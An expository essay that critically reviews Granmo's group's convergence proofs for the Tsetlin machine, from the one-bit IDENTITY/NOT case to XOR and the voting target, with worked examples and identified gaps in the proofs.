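# Convergence proofs for the Tsetlin machine by Ole-Christoffer Granmo's research group

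## How a Tsetlin machine learns, and what a convergence proof has to show

The Tsetlin machine is a machine-learning algorithm that classifies binary data using short logical rules, such as "x₁ and not x₂". Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a professor at the University of Agder in Norway, introduced it in *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018). It learns by moving many small integer counters up or down by one, rather than by adjusting real-valued weights as a neural network does. The counters move in response to rewards and penalties that are partly random. Each counter determines whether one rule includes a particular condition, such as "not x₂", so anyone can read the learned rules from the counters after training. The counters are Tsetlin automata, which M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

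From 2020 on, Granmo and his colleagues, chiefly Xuan Zhang and Lei Jiao, wrote a series of proofs that this training procedure settles on the right rule. They began with the one-bit functions IDENTITY, which copies its input, and NOT, which flips it. They then turned to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, and by 2026 they had also covered AND, OR and longer inputs.

### Automata, literals and clauses

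A Tsetlin automaton chooses between two actions and has 2N states, N for each action. N is called its depth. In a Tsetlin machine the actions are "include" and "exclude". The one-bit proof uses states 1 to N for include and states N+1 to 2N for exclude (Granmo's original paper has them the other way round). A reward moves the automaton one state away from the border between the two halves, unless it is already in the end state. A penalty moves it one state towards the other half, and it switches action if this takes it across the border. Granmo added a third response, inaction, which leaves the state unchanged. Greater depth makes switching slower, because an automaton in state 2N has to receive N more penalties than rewards before it switches from exclude to include.

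Each automaton includes or excludes one literal, which is an input bit or its negation. Two input bits give four literals: x₁, ¬x₁, x₂ and ¬x₂. A team of automata, one per literal, builds a clause, which is the AND of the literals the team includes. If the team includes x₁ and ¬x₂ and excludes the rest, the clause outputs 1 on the input (1, 0) and 0 on every other input. If the team includes both x₁ and ¬x₁, the clause is a contradiction and always outputs 0.

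A team may also exclude every literal, which leaves an empty clause. An empty clause outputs 1 during training and 0 during testing, although an empty conjunction is always 1 in standard logic. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators*, justify the 0 on empirical grounds, because it tends to raise accuracy on new data. Their proof concerns training, where the value is 1.

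A full machine has many clauses, which vote on the class of an input. Once the votes for an input reach a target T, that input triggers no further Type I feedback.

### The two feedback tables

Training takes one labelled sample at a time. A sample with label 1 triggers Type I feedback, which pushes a clause to match it, and a sample with label 0 triggers Type II feedback, which pushes a clause to reject it. Each automaton's response depends on the clause's output, the value of the automaton's literal, and the automaton's current action. The granularity parameter s, which is at least 1, sets the probabilities in Type I feedback and governs how many literals clauses tend to include. Granmo's experiments used values from 3 to 40.

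Type I feedback (label 1):

| Clause output | Literal value | Current action | Reward | Inaction | Penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Include | (s−1)/s | 1/s | 0 | Keep a literal that fits the sample |
| 1 | 1 | Exclude | 0 | 1/s | (s−1)/s | Draw in another literal that fits |
| 1 | 0 | Include | – | – | – | Impossible: this literal would make the clause output 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Exclude | 1/s | (s−1)/s | 0 | Keep out a literal that would break the match |
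| 0 | 1 | Include | 0 | (s−1)/s | 1/s | Loosen a clause that missed the sample |
| 0 | 1 | Exclude | 1/s | (s−1)/s | 0 | Keep the clause from growing stricter |
| 0 | 0 | Include | 0 | (s−1)/s | 1/s | Remove a literal that caused the miss |
| 0 | 0 | Exclude | 1/s | (s−1)/s | 0 | Keep out a literal that would cause a miss |

Type II feedback (label 0):

| Clause output | Literal value | Current action | Reward | Inaction | Penalty | Purpose |
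|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Include | 0 | 1 | 0 | Nothing to fix: the literal cannot block this sample |
| 1 | 1 | Exclude | 0 | 1 | 0 | Nothing to gain: adding the literal would not help |
| 1 | 0 | Include | – | – | – | Impossible, as above |
| 1 | 0 | Exclude | 0 | 0 | 1 | Draw in a literal that would block the false match |
| 0 | 1 or 0 | Include or exclude | 0 | 1 | 0 | The clause already rejects the sample |

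With s = 4, each update pushes the literals true of a positive sample towards inclusion with probability 3/4 if the clause matches the sample, and pushes literals towards exclusion with probability 1/4 if the clause misses it. Clauses therefore become more specific until they start to miss too many positive samples. Type II feedback has only one active entry, which pushes literals towards inclusion with probability 1. Once the clause includes a literal of value 0, it outputs 0 and Type II feedback on that sample stops.

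Granmo also describes a "boosted" variant, in which 1 replaces (s−1)/s and 0 replaces 1/s when the clause and the literal are both 1. He used it in his experiments on flowers, pen-written digits and MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits). The convergence papers analyse the unboosted tables, so their theorems apply to a slightly different algorithm from the one he tested in those experiments.

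### One update by hand

For example, with a one-bit input x and a single clause, there are two literals, x and ¬x, each with its own automaton. Both automata exclude their literals, and the automaton for x is in state N+3. The sample x = 0, y = 0 arrives.

The clause is empty, so it outputs 1. The label is 0, so the clause receives Type II feedback. The literal x has value 0 and its automaton excludes it. With a clause output of 1, this is the only active entry in the table, so the automaton receives a penalty with probability 1 and moves to N+2, one step closer to include. The literal ¬x has value 1, so its automaton doesn't move. After two more copies of the same sample, x's automaton reaches state N and the clause becomes "x". The clause now outputs 0 on this sample, and further copies change nothing.

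Learning depends on the rule that an empty clause outputs 1 during training. If it output 0, Type II feedback would have no effect on it, and Type I feedback would only reward its exclusions. Since training starts with every literal excluded, no clause would ever acquire a literal.

### Markov chains and resting points

Each update depends on the automata's current positions, the sample, and some random numbers. If samples arrive independently, training is therefore a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Each state of the chain is a configuration of the whole machine, meaning the positions of all its automata. The number of configurations is finite but can be very large. One clause on one bit with N = 100 has 200², or 40,000, configurations. In one test, on XOR with ten irrelevant extra bits, Granmo used 20 clauses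 with 24 automata each and 100 states per automaton, which gives 10⁹⁶⁰ configurations.

An absorbing state is a configuration that no further sample can change. The term is also useful for a set of configurations in which the automata may still move deeper but can no longer change their actions, which fixes the rule. Zhang, Jiao and Granmo (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*, use the strict sense, in which a machine has converged when the states of its automata no longer change.

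A chain with exactly one absorbing state may never reach it. For example, in a chain with states A, B and C, suppose C is absorbing, A always leads to B, and B always leads back to A. A chain that starts in A then never reaches C. If B instead leads to C one time in a hundred and otherwise back to A, the chance that the chain has not reached C after k visits to B is 0.99ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

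The same reasoning covers every finite chain in which the absorbing state can be reached from every other state. For such a chain, there are a number of steps m and a probability p above zero such that, from any state, the chain is absorbed within m steps with probability at least p. The probability that it has not been absorbed after km steps is therefore at most (1−p)ᵏ. If some state has no path to the absorbing state, the chain may never be absorbed, even if there is only one absorbing state.

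Almost sure convergence here means that the machine reaches the intended rule with probability 1 as the number of samples goes to infinity. It doesn't limit how many samples this takes, so the theorem holds even if p is one in a trillion.

Some chains never settle in one state. For example, contradictory samples might make an automaton of depth 1 leave include with probability 0.1 and leave exclude with probability 0.3. It keeps switching forever, but in the long run it spends 75% of its time in include. Those long-run shares form the chain's stationary distribution. With greater depth, the share of the better action can approach 100%. This is a weaker result than absorption, because at any finite depth the automaton still switches actions occasionally. The Agder papers use stationary distributions for noisy one-bit data and absorbing states in the 2026 work, and they use the word "converges"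 for both.

The group often holds some automata fixed and studies how the others move, so a pair of actions can look like a resting point only because the other automata cannot move. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR* (2021) deals with such "absorbing-like" cases. In one of them, excluding both literals of the first bit is stable only while the second bit's automata both include or both exclude their literals, and neither of those arrangements lasts. So this is not a true resting point, but ruling it out does not show that the system can reach the true one from every state.

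### What Granmo proved in 2018

Granmo's first paper on the Tsetlin machine already included a theoretical argument. In the abstract of its final version, from January 2021, he promises "learning without local optima, only global ones". He analyzes training as a game between the automata, with a payoff of +1 for a reward, −1 for a penalty and 0 for inaction. In a Nash equilibrium, no automaton could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own action.

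He assumes that each class consists of sub-patterns, and that each sub-pattern is the set of inputs matching a particular clause. That clause must match more than 1/s of the class, but less than 1/s if any other literal is added. For noise-free data, his payoff formulas then simplify. Let q be the share of class-1 samples that the clause matches with a given literal in it. Per class-1 sample, the average payoff for including the literal is q − 1/s. The average payoff for excluding it is 1/s − q, minus a penalty for the class-0 samples that the literal would have screened out.

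It follows quickly that the correct clauses are equilibria. Granmo's first theorem states that, for a single clause without noise, they are the only equilibria in which every action earns a positive payoff. This condition matters because a Tsetlin automaton drifts back to the border between its actions when even the better action receives more penalties than rewards. A second theorem covers randomly flipped labels, provided the classes are equally common and s is suitably increased. A third covers many clauses and states that equilibrium occurs only when exactly T clauses represent each sub-pattern.

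The word "only" in the first theorem depends on an invalid step. Granmo rules out clauses that also match class-0 inputs by assuming that q is roughly 1/s, on the grounds that his earlier cases cover everything else. Those cases cover included literals with q below 1/s and excluded literals with q above it, but not excluded literals with q below 1/s.

A small example shows that this can matter. Let the label be the XOR of x₁ and x₂, let x₃ be a coin flip with no bearing on the label, let 80% of samples belong to class 1, let the two input pairs within each class be equally common, and set s = 2.5. The useless clause "x₃" then passes Granmo's test for an equilibrium:

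| Literal | Action | Expected payoff | Payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | Include | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| ¬x₃ | Exclude | +0.22 | −0.32 |
| x₁, ¬x₁, x₂ or ¬x₂ (each) | Exclude | +0.07 | −0.12 |

Every action earns a positive payoff, and no automaton gains by switching. This particular trap disappears when the classes are equally common. Reading Granmo's assumptions as ruling out any rival clause that frequent could also save the theorem, although his formula limits only the inputs that no sub-pattern covers.

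Even with the gap closed, an equilibrium is only a state where training could stop, and the theorems do not show how training would get there. During training, all the automata of a clause update at once, on single samples rather than on averages. Granmo's fourth theorem comes closest to describing how training moves. It states that, with T = 1 and positive clauses only, any single switch that raises classification accuracy also raises the switching automaton's payoff. A convergence guarantee would call for the converse. If every switch that raised an automaton's payoff also raised accuracy, any sequence of such switches would have to end, because accuracy cannot keep rising forever in a finite game. Granmo notes that the converse fails, because the feedback also rewards switches that have no effect on accuracy.

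Granmo is fairly open in his paper about the limits of the theory. He notes that earlier researchers had shown rational behaviour for teams of finite-state automata only in certain cases, with infinite memory and restricted payoffs, and then he turns to experiments. In the conclusion, he says the equilibria "explain" how the automata converge on five benchmarks, which is more than the theorems show.

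### Why the group wanted proofs

The Tsetlin machine performed well in experiments. On the XOR test, with 40% of the labels flipped at random, Granmo reported 99.3% accuracy on clean test data, against 95.4% for a neural network. On MNIST the machine reached 98.2%, close to the 98.6% of a two-layer network. Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite similar results, along with applications in text classification and low-power hardware, but note that nobody had yet analysed whether training converges. They propose analysing four basic cases (IDENTITY/NOT, AND, OR and XOR) as a foundation for more complex expressions. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator*, likewise justify their work by noting that many papers had explored the machine empirically, while many of its properties lacked a mathematical analysis.

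Both papers put interpretability first among the machine's advantages. They argue that explanations of a deep network's decisions are usually approximations made after the fact, whereas a clause is the model itself. That is a fair point about reading the model, but a readable rule can still be wrong, and being able to read it gives no assurance about the process that produced it.

A convergence proof for the Tsetlin machine has to address the machine's own learning procedure, even for operators as easy to learn as AND and OR. Many other algorithms learn these operators with guarantees, as Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge, but those guarantees do not transfer to a different learning procedure. Five questions help determine how much each proof establishes.

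1. Is the right rule a resting point? Once the automata encode it, no sample that can still occur should be able to dislodge them.
2. Is it reached from every start? Training begins with all literals excluded, but random updates can carry a machine into many other configurations, and a path to the right rule has to exist from each of them.
3. How fast? Granmo's XOR test used 200 passes over 5,000 samples, a million in all. A theorem about infinitely many samples may or may not describe what happens by then.
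4. What happens with noisy data? A wrong label can push automata away from a correct rule, so a resting point for clean data may stop being one.
5. Does the result extend to inputs of practical size? Granmo's MNIST machine had 40,000 clauses over 784 pixels, which comes to about 63 million automata. The one-bit proof has two.

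## One-bit functions: the IDENTITY and NOT proof

The simplest Tsetlin machine has one input bit x, one clause and two automata, one for the literal x and one for ¬x. Zhang and colleagues analysed it in their 2020 preprint, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2022. One clause is enough because only one input value should produce output 1, so there is no voting and the target T is not used. Training starts with both automata in randomly chosen exclude states.

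Noise-free IDENTITY data contain two kinds of sample. The sample (1, 1), meaning x = 1 with label 1, arrives with probability c, and (0, 0) arrives with probability 1−c. The clause has four possible forms, and the feedback tables fix what each sample does to each of them:

| Clause | On sample (1, 1) | On sample (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | x automaton towards include, probability (s−1)/s; ¬x automaton deeper into exclude, 1/s | x automaton towards include, probability 1 |
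| ¬x | x automaton deeper into exclude, 1/s; ¬x automaton towards exclude, 1/s | x automaton towards include, probability 1 |
| x | x automaton deeper into include, (s−1)/s; ¬x automaton deeper into exclude, 1/s | No change |
| x ∧ ¬x | Both automata towards exclude, 1/s each | No change |

### The noise-free theorem

The theorem states that the clause converges to x whenever c is above zero. The proof has two steps, one for each automaton.

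The ¬x automaton moves only on the sample (1, 1), and only towards exclude or deeper into it. It does so with probability c/s per sample in all four rows, whatever the x automaton does. It needs at most N such moves to reach exclude, and each takes s/c samples on average, so it reaches exclude with probability 1 and stays there.

That leaves only the rows for the empty clause and for x. While the clause is empty, the x automaton moves only towards include, with probability (s−1)c/s + (1−c) per sample. Once it includes x, it can only move deeper into the include states. Both automata end up in their deepest states, where no clean sample can move them, so the machine is in a strictly absorbing state.

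The NOT case follows by symmetry. Flipping the labels swaps the roles of x and ¬x, so the condition becomes that x = 0 must sometimes occur.

The proof is sound. It shows that, for clean one-bit data, the right rule is a resting point and the machine reaches it from every start, which settles the first two of the five questions. It works because neither step needs an assumption about the other automaton that could later fail. The argument also doesn't depend on depth, because a deeper automaton has more states to cross but never moves backward. N = 1 is therefore enough, as the authors remark.

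The word "surely" in the theorem is too strong. A machine that starts at ¬x could in principle draw inaction on every (1, 1) sample. The probability that the ¬x automaton hasn't moved after k samples is (1 − c/s)ᵏ, which is positive for every k but shrinks to zero as k grows, so the convergence is almost sure. Jiao and colleagues used "almost surely" for XOR, and Zhang and colleagues describe the one-bit result the same way in their 2026 paper.

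The proof excludes the minor corner case s = 1, which the paper's definition of s allows. If s = 1 and every sample is (1, 1), the empty clause never acquires a literal.

### Why the theorem excludes c = 0

If x is always 0, no sample has label 1 and the ¬x automaton never changes state, so the outcome depends on its initial state. If both literals start excluded, as is usual, Type II feedback still causes the clause to include x, and the machine learns the right rule. If ¬x starts included, the clause can't converge to x.

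In this second case, the clause always ends as the contradiction x ∧ ¬x. The clause ¬x outputs 1 on the sample (0, 0), so Type II feedback penalises the exclusion of x every time. Zhang and colleagues incorrectly write that the x automaton can end in either include or exclude, depending on its initial state. Their list of transitions contains the penalty for excluding x, but the diagram they argue from omits it. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the first step of the proof uses only the ¬x automaton.

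### How long it takes

The paper gives no convergence times, but the case N = 1 has only four configurations, so the times can be calculated from the feedback tables. The figures here come from such calculations, with s = 10 and c = 0.5, and not from the paper.

When the clause is empty, each sample adds x to it with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95. Reaching the correct clause therefore takes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, samples on average.

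From the wrong clause ¬x, a sample leads to the empty clause with probability 0.05 and to the contradiction with probability 0.5. From the contradiction, the probabilities are 0.005 for the empty clause, 0.045 for ¬x and 0.045 for x. Writing E, W and K for the mean times from the empty clause, the wrong clause and the contradiction gives:

- 0.55 W = 1 + 0.05 E + 0.5 K
- 0.095 K = 1 + 0.005 E + 0.045 W

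With E = 1.05, the solution is W ≈ 20.3 and K ≈ 20.2. Nearly all of each value is the wait for the ¬x automaton to leave the include action, which takes s/c = 20 samples on average.

These times grow with the automaton depth N. With N = 100 and both automata in their deepest exclude states, the machine needs about 105 samples. If ¬x starts in its deepest include state, the machine needs about 2,000. A smaller s removes wrong literals faster but adds correct ones more slowly. At s = 2 and N = 1, the time to remove ¬x drops to 4 samples, and the time from the empty clause rises to 1.33. Removing a wrong literal takes proportionally longer when positive samples (those with label 1) are rarer, so with s = 10 and c = 0.001 a single step takes 10,000 samples on average.

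### Noisy labels and Lemma 1

For noisy data, let a be the probability that an input x = 1 has label 1, and b the probability that an input x = 0 has label 1. Clean IDENTITY data have a = 1 and b = 0. When a and b are strictly between 0 and 1, all four combinations of input and label occur, and each automaton can now move in both directions.

The paper's main tool is Lemma 1, which concerns a single automaton. Suppose it moves towards exclude with probability α per sample, whichever half it is in. It moves towards include with probability β from the include half and γ from the exclude half. The lemma covers the limit of infinite depth:

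- If α < min(β, γ), the automaton selects include with probability 1.
- If α > max(β, γ), it selects exclude with probability 1.

The proof computes the stationary distribution. In the long run, moves in the two directions between neighbouring states must balance. Counting from the deepest include state, each state in the include half therefore has α/β times the probability of the one before it, and in the exclude half the factor is α/γ. If both factors are below 1, the probabilities shrink geometrically. Every exclude state is at least N steps from the deepest include state, so the total probability of the exclude half goes to zero as N grows.

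In this machine, γ is never smaller than β. If α lies between them, the automaton drifts towards the border from both sides and keeps switching between actions.

Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to each automaton while holding the other's action fixed. For the clause x to last, two things must be true. With ¬x excluded, the x automaton must favour include, which requires b(1−c)/s < (s−1)ac/s. With x included, the ¬x automaton must favour exclude, which requires (ac + b(1−c))/s > (1−a)c. Writing p = ac + b(1−c) for the share of positive samples, these and the matching conditions for the other clauses become:

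| Long-run clause | Range of s | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| x (IDENTITY) | p/(ac) < s < p/((1−a)c) | a > 0.5 |
| ¬x (NOT) | p/(b(1−c)) < s < p/((1−b)(1−c)) | b > 0.5 |
| Empty | 1 < s < the smaller of p/(ac + (1−b)(1−c)) and p/(b(1−c) + (1−a)c) | a > 0.5 and b > 0.5 |

The first two rows mean that a clause must match more than 1/s of the positive samples, which is the frequency condition Granmo assumed in 2018. It must also make fewer false matches than 1/s times the number of positive samples. If a and b are both below 0.5, no value of s works, because the machine is built to describe the inputs with label 1. The authors suggest swapping the two types of feedback in that case.

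For example, let a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, so p = 0.55. The IDENTITY interval runs from 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22 to 0.55/0.05 = 11, and the other two intervals are empty. Above s = 11, the pressure from positive samples to exclude ¬x is too weak to offset the mislabelled (1, 0) samples, which favour including it. At s = 20, a deep machine would include ¬x about 45% of the time, and its clause would be a contradiction whenever it did. Values like 20 are within the range Granmo used in his experiments.

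### What "converges" means here

The noise-free theorem proves absorption, but the noisy result covers only long-run shares of time as depth goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that wrong labels also rule out absorption for AND, OR and XOR.

Depth therefore matters a great deal once there is noise. With a = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 0.5 and s = 5, well inside the IDENTITY interval, the four-configuration machine with N = 1 has these long-run shares, again calculated from the feedback tables:

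| Clause | Share of time |
|---|---|
| x | 64.0% |
| x ∧ ¬x | 27.6% |
| ¬x | 5.7% |
| Empty | 2.7% |

Greater depth quickly reduces the errors. If the x automaton stays at include, the ¬x automaton spends 31% of its time in the wrong half at N = 1, but only about 0.02% at N = 10. The authors say more generally that deeper automata tolerate more noise.

### Capturing a rare pattern

According to the paper's abstract, the machine can "capture arbitrarily rare patterns" if s is set suitably. Suppose x = 1 in only 5% of samples, and the label is 1 in 90% of those samples and in 60% of the samples where x = 0. Then a = 0.9, b = 0.6, c = 0.05 and p = 0.615.

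The clause ¬x matches 93% of the positive samples, and its interval for s is about 1.08 to 1.62. The clause x matches only 7% of them, and its interval is about 13.7 to 123. Setting s = 1.5 should therefore produce the common pattern, and setting s = 20 should produce the rare one. No clause meets the conditions when s is between about 1.62 and 13.7. As c shrinks, the interval for x moves towards infinity, but its upper end stays nine times its lower end, so a suitable s always exists in theory.

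A clause can "capture" the pattern and still classify poorly. Here the clause x has high precision, since 90% of the inputs it matches have label 1, but it gives the right label for only 42.5% of samples, compared with 57.5% for ¬x. A full machine could use x alongside other clauses.

The authors call this control over pattern frequency "a unique property of TMs", but they don't compare it with any other method. Frequent pattern mining, which they describe as the foundation of how the machine forms clauses, also lets users set a minimum frequency.

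### Where the argument from trends breaks down

Lemma 1 describes one automaton whose partner never changes its action. To infer how the pair behaves when both can change, Zhang and colleagues work out which way each automaton tends to move under each action of the other, then trace where these "trends" lead. They give details for one range of s with c = 0.5 and a > b > 0.5. They leave other ranges to the reader and omit the derivation for unbalanced inputs, which include the rare-pattern case.

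When the label is usually 1 for only one of the two input values, the trends lead to the right answer. In the example with b = 0.2, the automaton for an included ¬x moves toward exclusion regardless of what the x automaton does, and the machine then switches to x. Problems arise when a and b are both above 0.5.

One problem is the claim that the machine converges to either x or ¬x where their intervals overlap. A finite machine with noisy labels has only one stationary distribution, so the share of time it spends on each clause in the long run can't depend on where it started. With a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the intervals overlap for s between 2.5 and 3.75. At s = 3 and N = 1, the clause is x about 57% of the time and ¬x about 16% of the time, wherever the machine starts. "Either" makes sense only as a description of where a deep machine may stay for a long time.

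The rare-pattern claim has a more serious gap. Return to that example with s = 20 and deep automata, and suppose the ¬x automaton is already well inside include. The x automaton then hovers at the border. The paper lists this combination as one in which the x automaton doesn't converge, and takes it no further. But the pair can stay there for a very long time, as one cycle of the x automaton shows:

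1. While the team includes both literals, the clause is a contradiction. Each positive sample penalises each automaton with probability 1/20. By the time the x automaton leaves include, the ¬x automaton has lost one step on average.
2. The clause is now ¬x, which matches the many x = 0 samples with label 1. These push the ¬x automaton deeper into include, by about 1.5 steps on average, before the x automaton returns.

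The ¬x automaton thus gains about half a step per cycle. It settles deep in its include states while the clause alternates between ¬x and the contradiction, spending about 92% of the time as the contradiction. The same calculation gives a net gain for every s above the NOT interval whenever b > 0.5.

A machine of finite depth will eventually escape, but the expected wait grows exponentially with N. The usual start also makes this outcome likely. From the empty clause, the ¬x automaton moves towards include by about 0.54 states per sample and the x automaton by about 0.39, so from equal depths ¬x usually gets there first. (With c = 0.5, the x automaton is the faster one, and the problem is less likely to arise.)

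So the rare pattern would last once learned within the interval from 13.7 to 123, but this doesn't show that a deep machine will learn it in any practical amount of time. The group later ran into this weakness of the frozen-automata method in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR*, although there it concerned states that only looked absorbing.

### The empty clause

The third row of the interval table has a different problem. When a and b are both above 0.5 and s is small enough, both automata settle on exclude. The authors interpret the resulting empty clause as accepting every input and count this as a success because both input values usually have label 1.

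That holds only during training, because under the paper's rule for testing, the empty clause outputs 0 for every input. With a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, it is then right 25% of the time, whereas always answering 1 would be right 75% of the time. The paper's voting rule returns 1 when the vote total is zero, but with a single positive clause it would return 1 whatever the clause had learned.

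## XOR: how two clauses come to learn different patterns

The one-bit functions needed only one clause, but XOR needs at least two. XOR is 1 on two inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and every literal that is true for one is false for the other. A clause that outputs 1 on both therefore can't include any literals, and during training an empty clause outputs 1 on every input. The machine can represent XOR with one clause for each of the two inputs, ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ for (0, 1) and x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ for (1, 0).

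The feedback tables take no account of what other clauses have learned. Every clause trains on the same samples under the same rules, so if both patterns are equally common, two clauses that have each learned a pattern will have learned the same one about half the time. If 90% of the positive samples are (0, 1), the feedback will push nearly every clause toward that pattern. The purpose of the voting target T is to spread the clauses across both patterns, and much of the XOR paper by Jiao and colleagues is about how it does so.

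### The voting target

For each sample, the machine counts the clauses that output 1. Call this number of votes v. Each clause then receives feedback with a probability that depends on v, with a separate random draw for each clause:

- On a sample with label 1, the probability of Type I feedback is u₁ = (T − min(v, T)) / 2T.
- On a sample with label 0, the probability of Type II feedback is u₂ = (T + min(v, T)) / 2T.

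These formulas apply when every clause votes for the class, as in the group's proofs. (A full machine also has clauses that vote against it.) As votes accumulate, u₁ falls from 1/2 to 0 and u₂ rises from 1/2 to 1. For T = 1 there are only two cases:

| Votes for the sample | u₁ (label 1) | u₂ (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 1 |

With T = 1, a single vote switches off Type I feedback, so clauses receive it only when they all output 0. In that case it can only push literals towards exclude. New literals are added only through Type II feedback. The parameter s still sets how quickly a clause that outputs 0 drops literals, but the inclusion probability (s−1)/s is never used.

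### Theorem 1: two clauses and 256 states

The first theorem is that at least one Tsetlin machine converges almost surely to XOR. The proof uses the smallest candidate, which has two clauses, four automata per clause and two states per automaton (N = 1), so its eight automata have 2⁸ = 256 joint states.

In two of these states, one clause is x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ and the other is ¬x₁ ∧ x₂. Both states are absorbing because each positive sample already has one vote, so u₁ = 0, and both clauses output 0 on the negative samples, so Type II feedback does nothing.

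To show that the machine ends up in one of the two, Jiao and colleagues computed the 256 × 256 matrix of transition probabilities for s = 10, T = 1 and four equally frequent samples. They then multiplied the matrix by itself until its entries stopped changing. Their code, mirrored at Ecosyste.ms' *cair/tm-xor-proof*, raises it to the power 1,000,000. In the result, every starting state leads to one of the two correct states with total probability 1. (The proof calls the other 254 states "recurrent", which would mean that the chain keeps returning to them. The matrix shows that it eventually leaves them for good.)

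This is an existence result, checked numerically at one setting, but it applies more widely than the authors say. Whether one state can reach another depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability. For this small machine, those transitions are the same for every finite s above 1 and every mix of samples in which all four occur, so the calculation covers all of those settings. It does not cover deeper automata or more clauses.

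One possible path shows how the clauses come to differ. Suppose clause 1 is already x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ and clause 2 is empty. The probabilities here follow from the feedback tables with s = 10:

| Sample | Effect on clause 2 | Clause 2 afterwards | Probability, given the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), label 0 | It outputs 1, so Type II adds both literals of value 0 | x₁ ∧ x₂ | 1 |
| (0, 1), label 1 | It outputs 0, and Type I removes x₁ but not x₂ | x₂ | 0.045 |
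| (1, 1), label 0 | It outputs 1, so Type II adds ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₂ | 1 |
| (0, 1), label 1 | It outputs 0, and Type I removes only ¬x₂ | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ | 0.0405 |

Clause 1 must keep its literals throughout. Neither clause votes for (0, 1) in the second and fourth steps, so clause 1 may also receive Type I feedback and lose a literal. It keeps them all with probability 0.905 each time. The chance that four samples produce exactly this path is about six in a million, but there are many other paths.

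The repository also includes a run with 100 states per action, s = 3.9, T = 1 and 200 passes over 8,000 samples. It ended with the two correct clauses, and all four included literals finished in state 101, the first include state in that code's numbering. They got no deeper because an included literal is rewarded only when its clause outputs 1 on a positive sample, and with T = 1 that output also turns Type I feedback off. So from the usual start, one penalty is enough to remove any included literal, however many states the automata have.

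### Theorem 2: five lemmas and a limit on T

The second theorem covers m clauses and automata of any depth. It rests on five lemmas:

1. If (0, 1) is the only positive sample, both negative samples also occur, and u₁ and u₂ stay above zero, any clause converges almost surely to ¬x₁ ∧ x₂.
2. If (1, 0) is the only positive sample, any clause converges to x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ under the same conditions.
3. If both positive samples occur and u₁ and u₂ stay above zero, no clause settles. Each (1, 0) sample can penalise the literals of ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, and each (0, 1) sample can penalise those of x₁ ∧ ¬x₂.
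4. If T is less than m, the votes for a pattern reach T at some point.
5. Once a pattern has T votes, its samples trigger no more Type I feedback, so only the other pattern's samples do.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the machine almost surely learns XOR when T ≤ m/2. Once T clauses represent one pattern, only samples of the other pattern trigger Type I feedback, and by Lemma 1 or 2, clauses then move towards that other pattern. When each pattern has T clauses, positive samples no longer trigger any feedback.

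Lemmas 4 and 5 assume that T votes mean T clauses have learned the pattern, but during training an empty clause votes for every input. When every literal is excluded at the start, each sample gets m votes, so Type I feedback is completely off although the machine has learned nothing.

No resting point exists when T > m/2. If a positive sample has fewer than T votes, some clause outputs 0 on it, and Type I feedback can still remove that clause's literals. A machine at rest therefore needs T votes for each of the two positive samples. Only an empty clause can vote for both, and Type II feedback can still change an empty clause, so the votes must come from 2T separate clauses, which is more than the m available.

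The authors conjecture that the machine still learns both patterns above the limit if T is not too close to m and s is large enough. They simulated five clauses with T = 3 and s = 10. At least two clauses covered each pattern in every observation, although the preprint doesn't say how many there were. In a few cases the fifth clause followed neither pattern. It was then usually empty, which does no harm in testing.

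The formulas for u₁ help explain this result. Suppose three clauses hold (0, 1) and two hold (1, 0). Samples of (0, 1) now have no effect, while samples of (1, 0) still trigger Type I feedback with probability 1/6. Each sample of (1, 0) therefore penalises any given literal in the three (0, 1) clauses with probability 1/60. Eventually one of the three loses its pattern, leaving two clauses for each pattern. A sample of a clause's own pattern then strengthens each of its literals with probability 0.15, while a sample of the other pattern weakens each with probability 1/60. The two pairs are therefore fairly stable, and the fifth clause moves between patterns. Jiao and colleagues suggest classifying inputs in this regime with a threshold of m − T votes, which is two here.

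The journal version, which Jiao and colleagues published online in 2022, has almost the same abstract as the preprint, with the same claims. The code repository mentions plots for T = 2 and T = 3 in the article's fourth section. In the preprint, that section is the conclusion and has no plots, so the authors probably added them for publication.

### Does the machine reach its resting point?

The proof of Lemma 1 uses a frozen-automata analysis to cover every combination of actions in a clause. Only the combination that forms the correct clause is stable, so the authors conclude that the clause converges to it. But the proof also needs to show that this combination can be reached from every other state.

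A short argument supplies one. Suppose (0, 1) arrives many times in a row. If the clause outputs 0, Type I feedback can penalise all its included literals until the clause is empty. The empty clause outputs 1, so further copies push ¬x₁ and x₂ towards include and the other two literals deeper into exclude. The clause becomes ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, and its automata reach their deepest states. (If the wrong literals leave first, the clause starts to output 1 before it is empty, which only shortens the path.)

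With favourable draws, the process takes fewer than 3N samples from any starting state, so the clause reaches this absorbing state almost surely. This proves Lemma 1 without freezing anything. It also rules out any other absorbing state, since the clause can reach this one from every state.

The argument also makes some errors in the paper's case tables harmless. Two entries in the appendix give ¬x₁ the value 0 when x₁ = 0. In the appendix, (0, 1) therefore pushes the ¬x₁ automaton of an empty clause towards exclude, but Type I feedback actually pushes it towards include. Zhang and colleagues reused these tables in 2026 and so counted the empty clause among their "absorbing-like" cases, although it isn't stable even with the other automata frozen.

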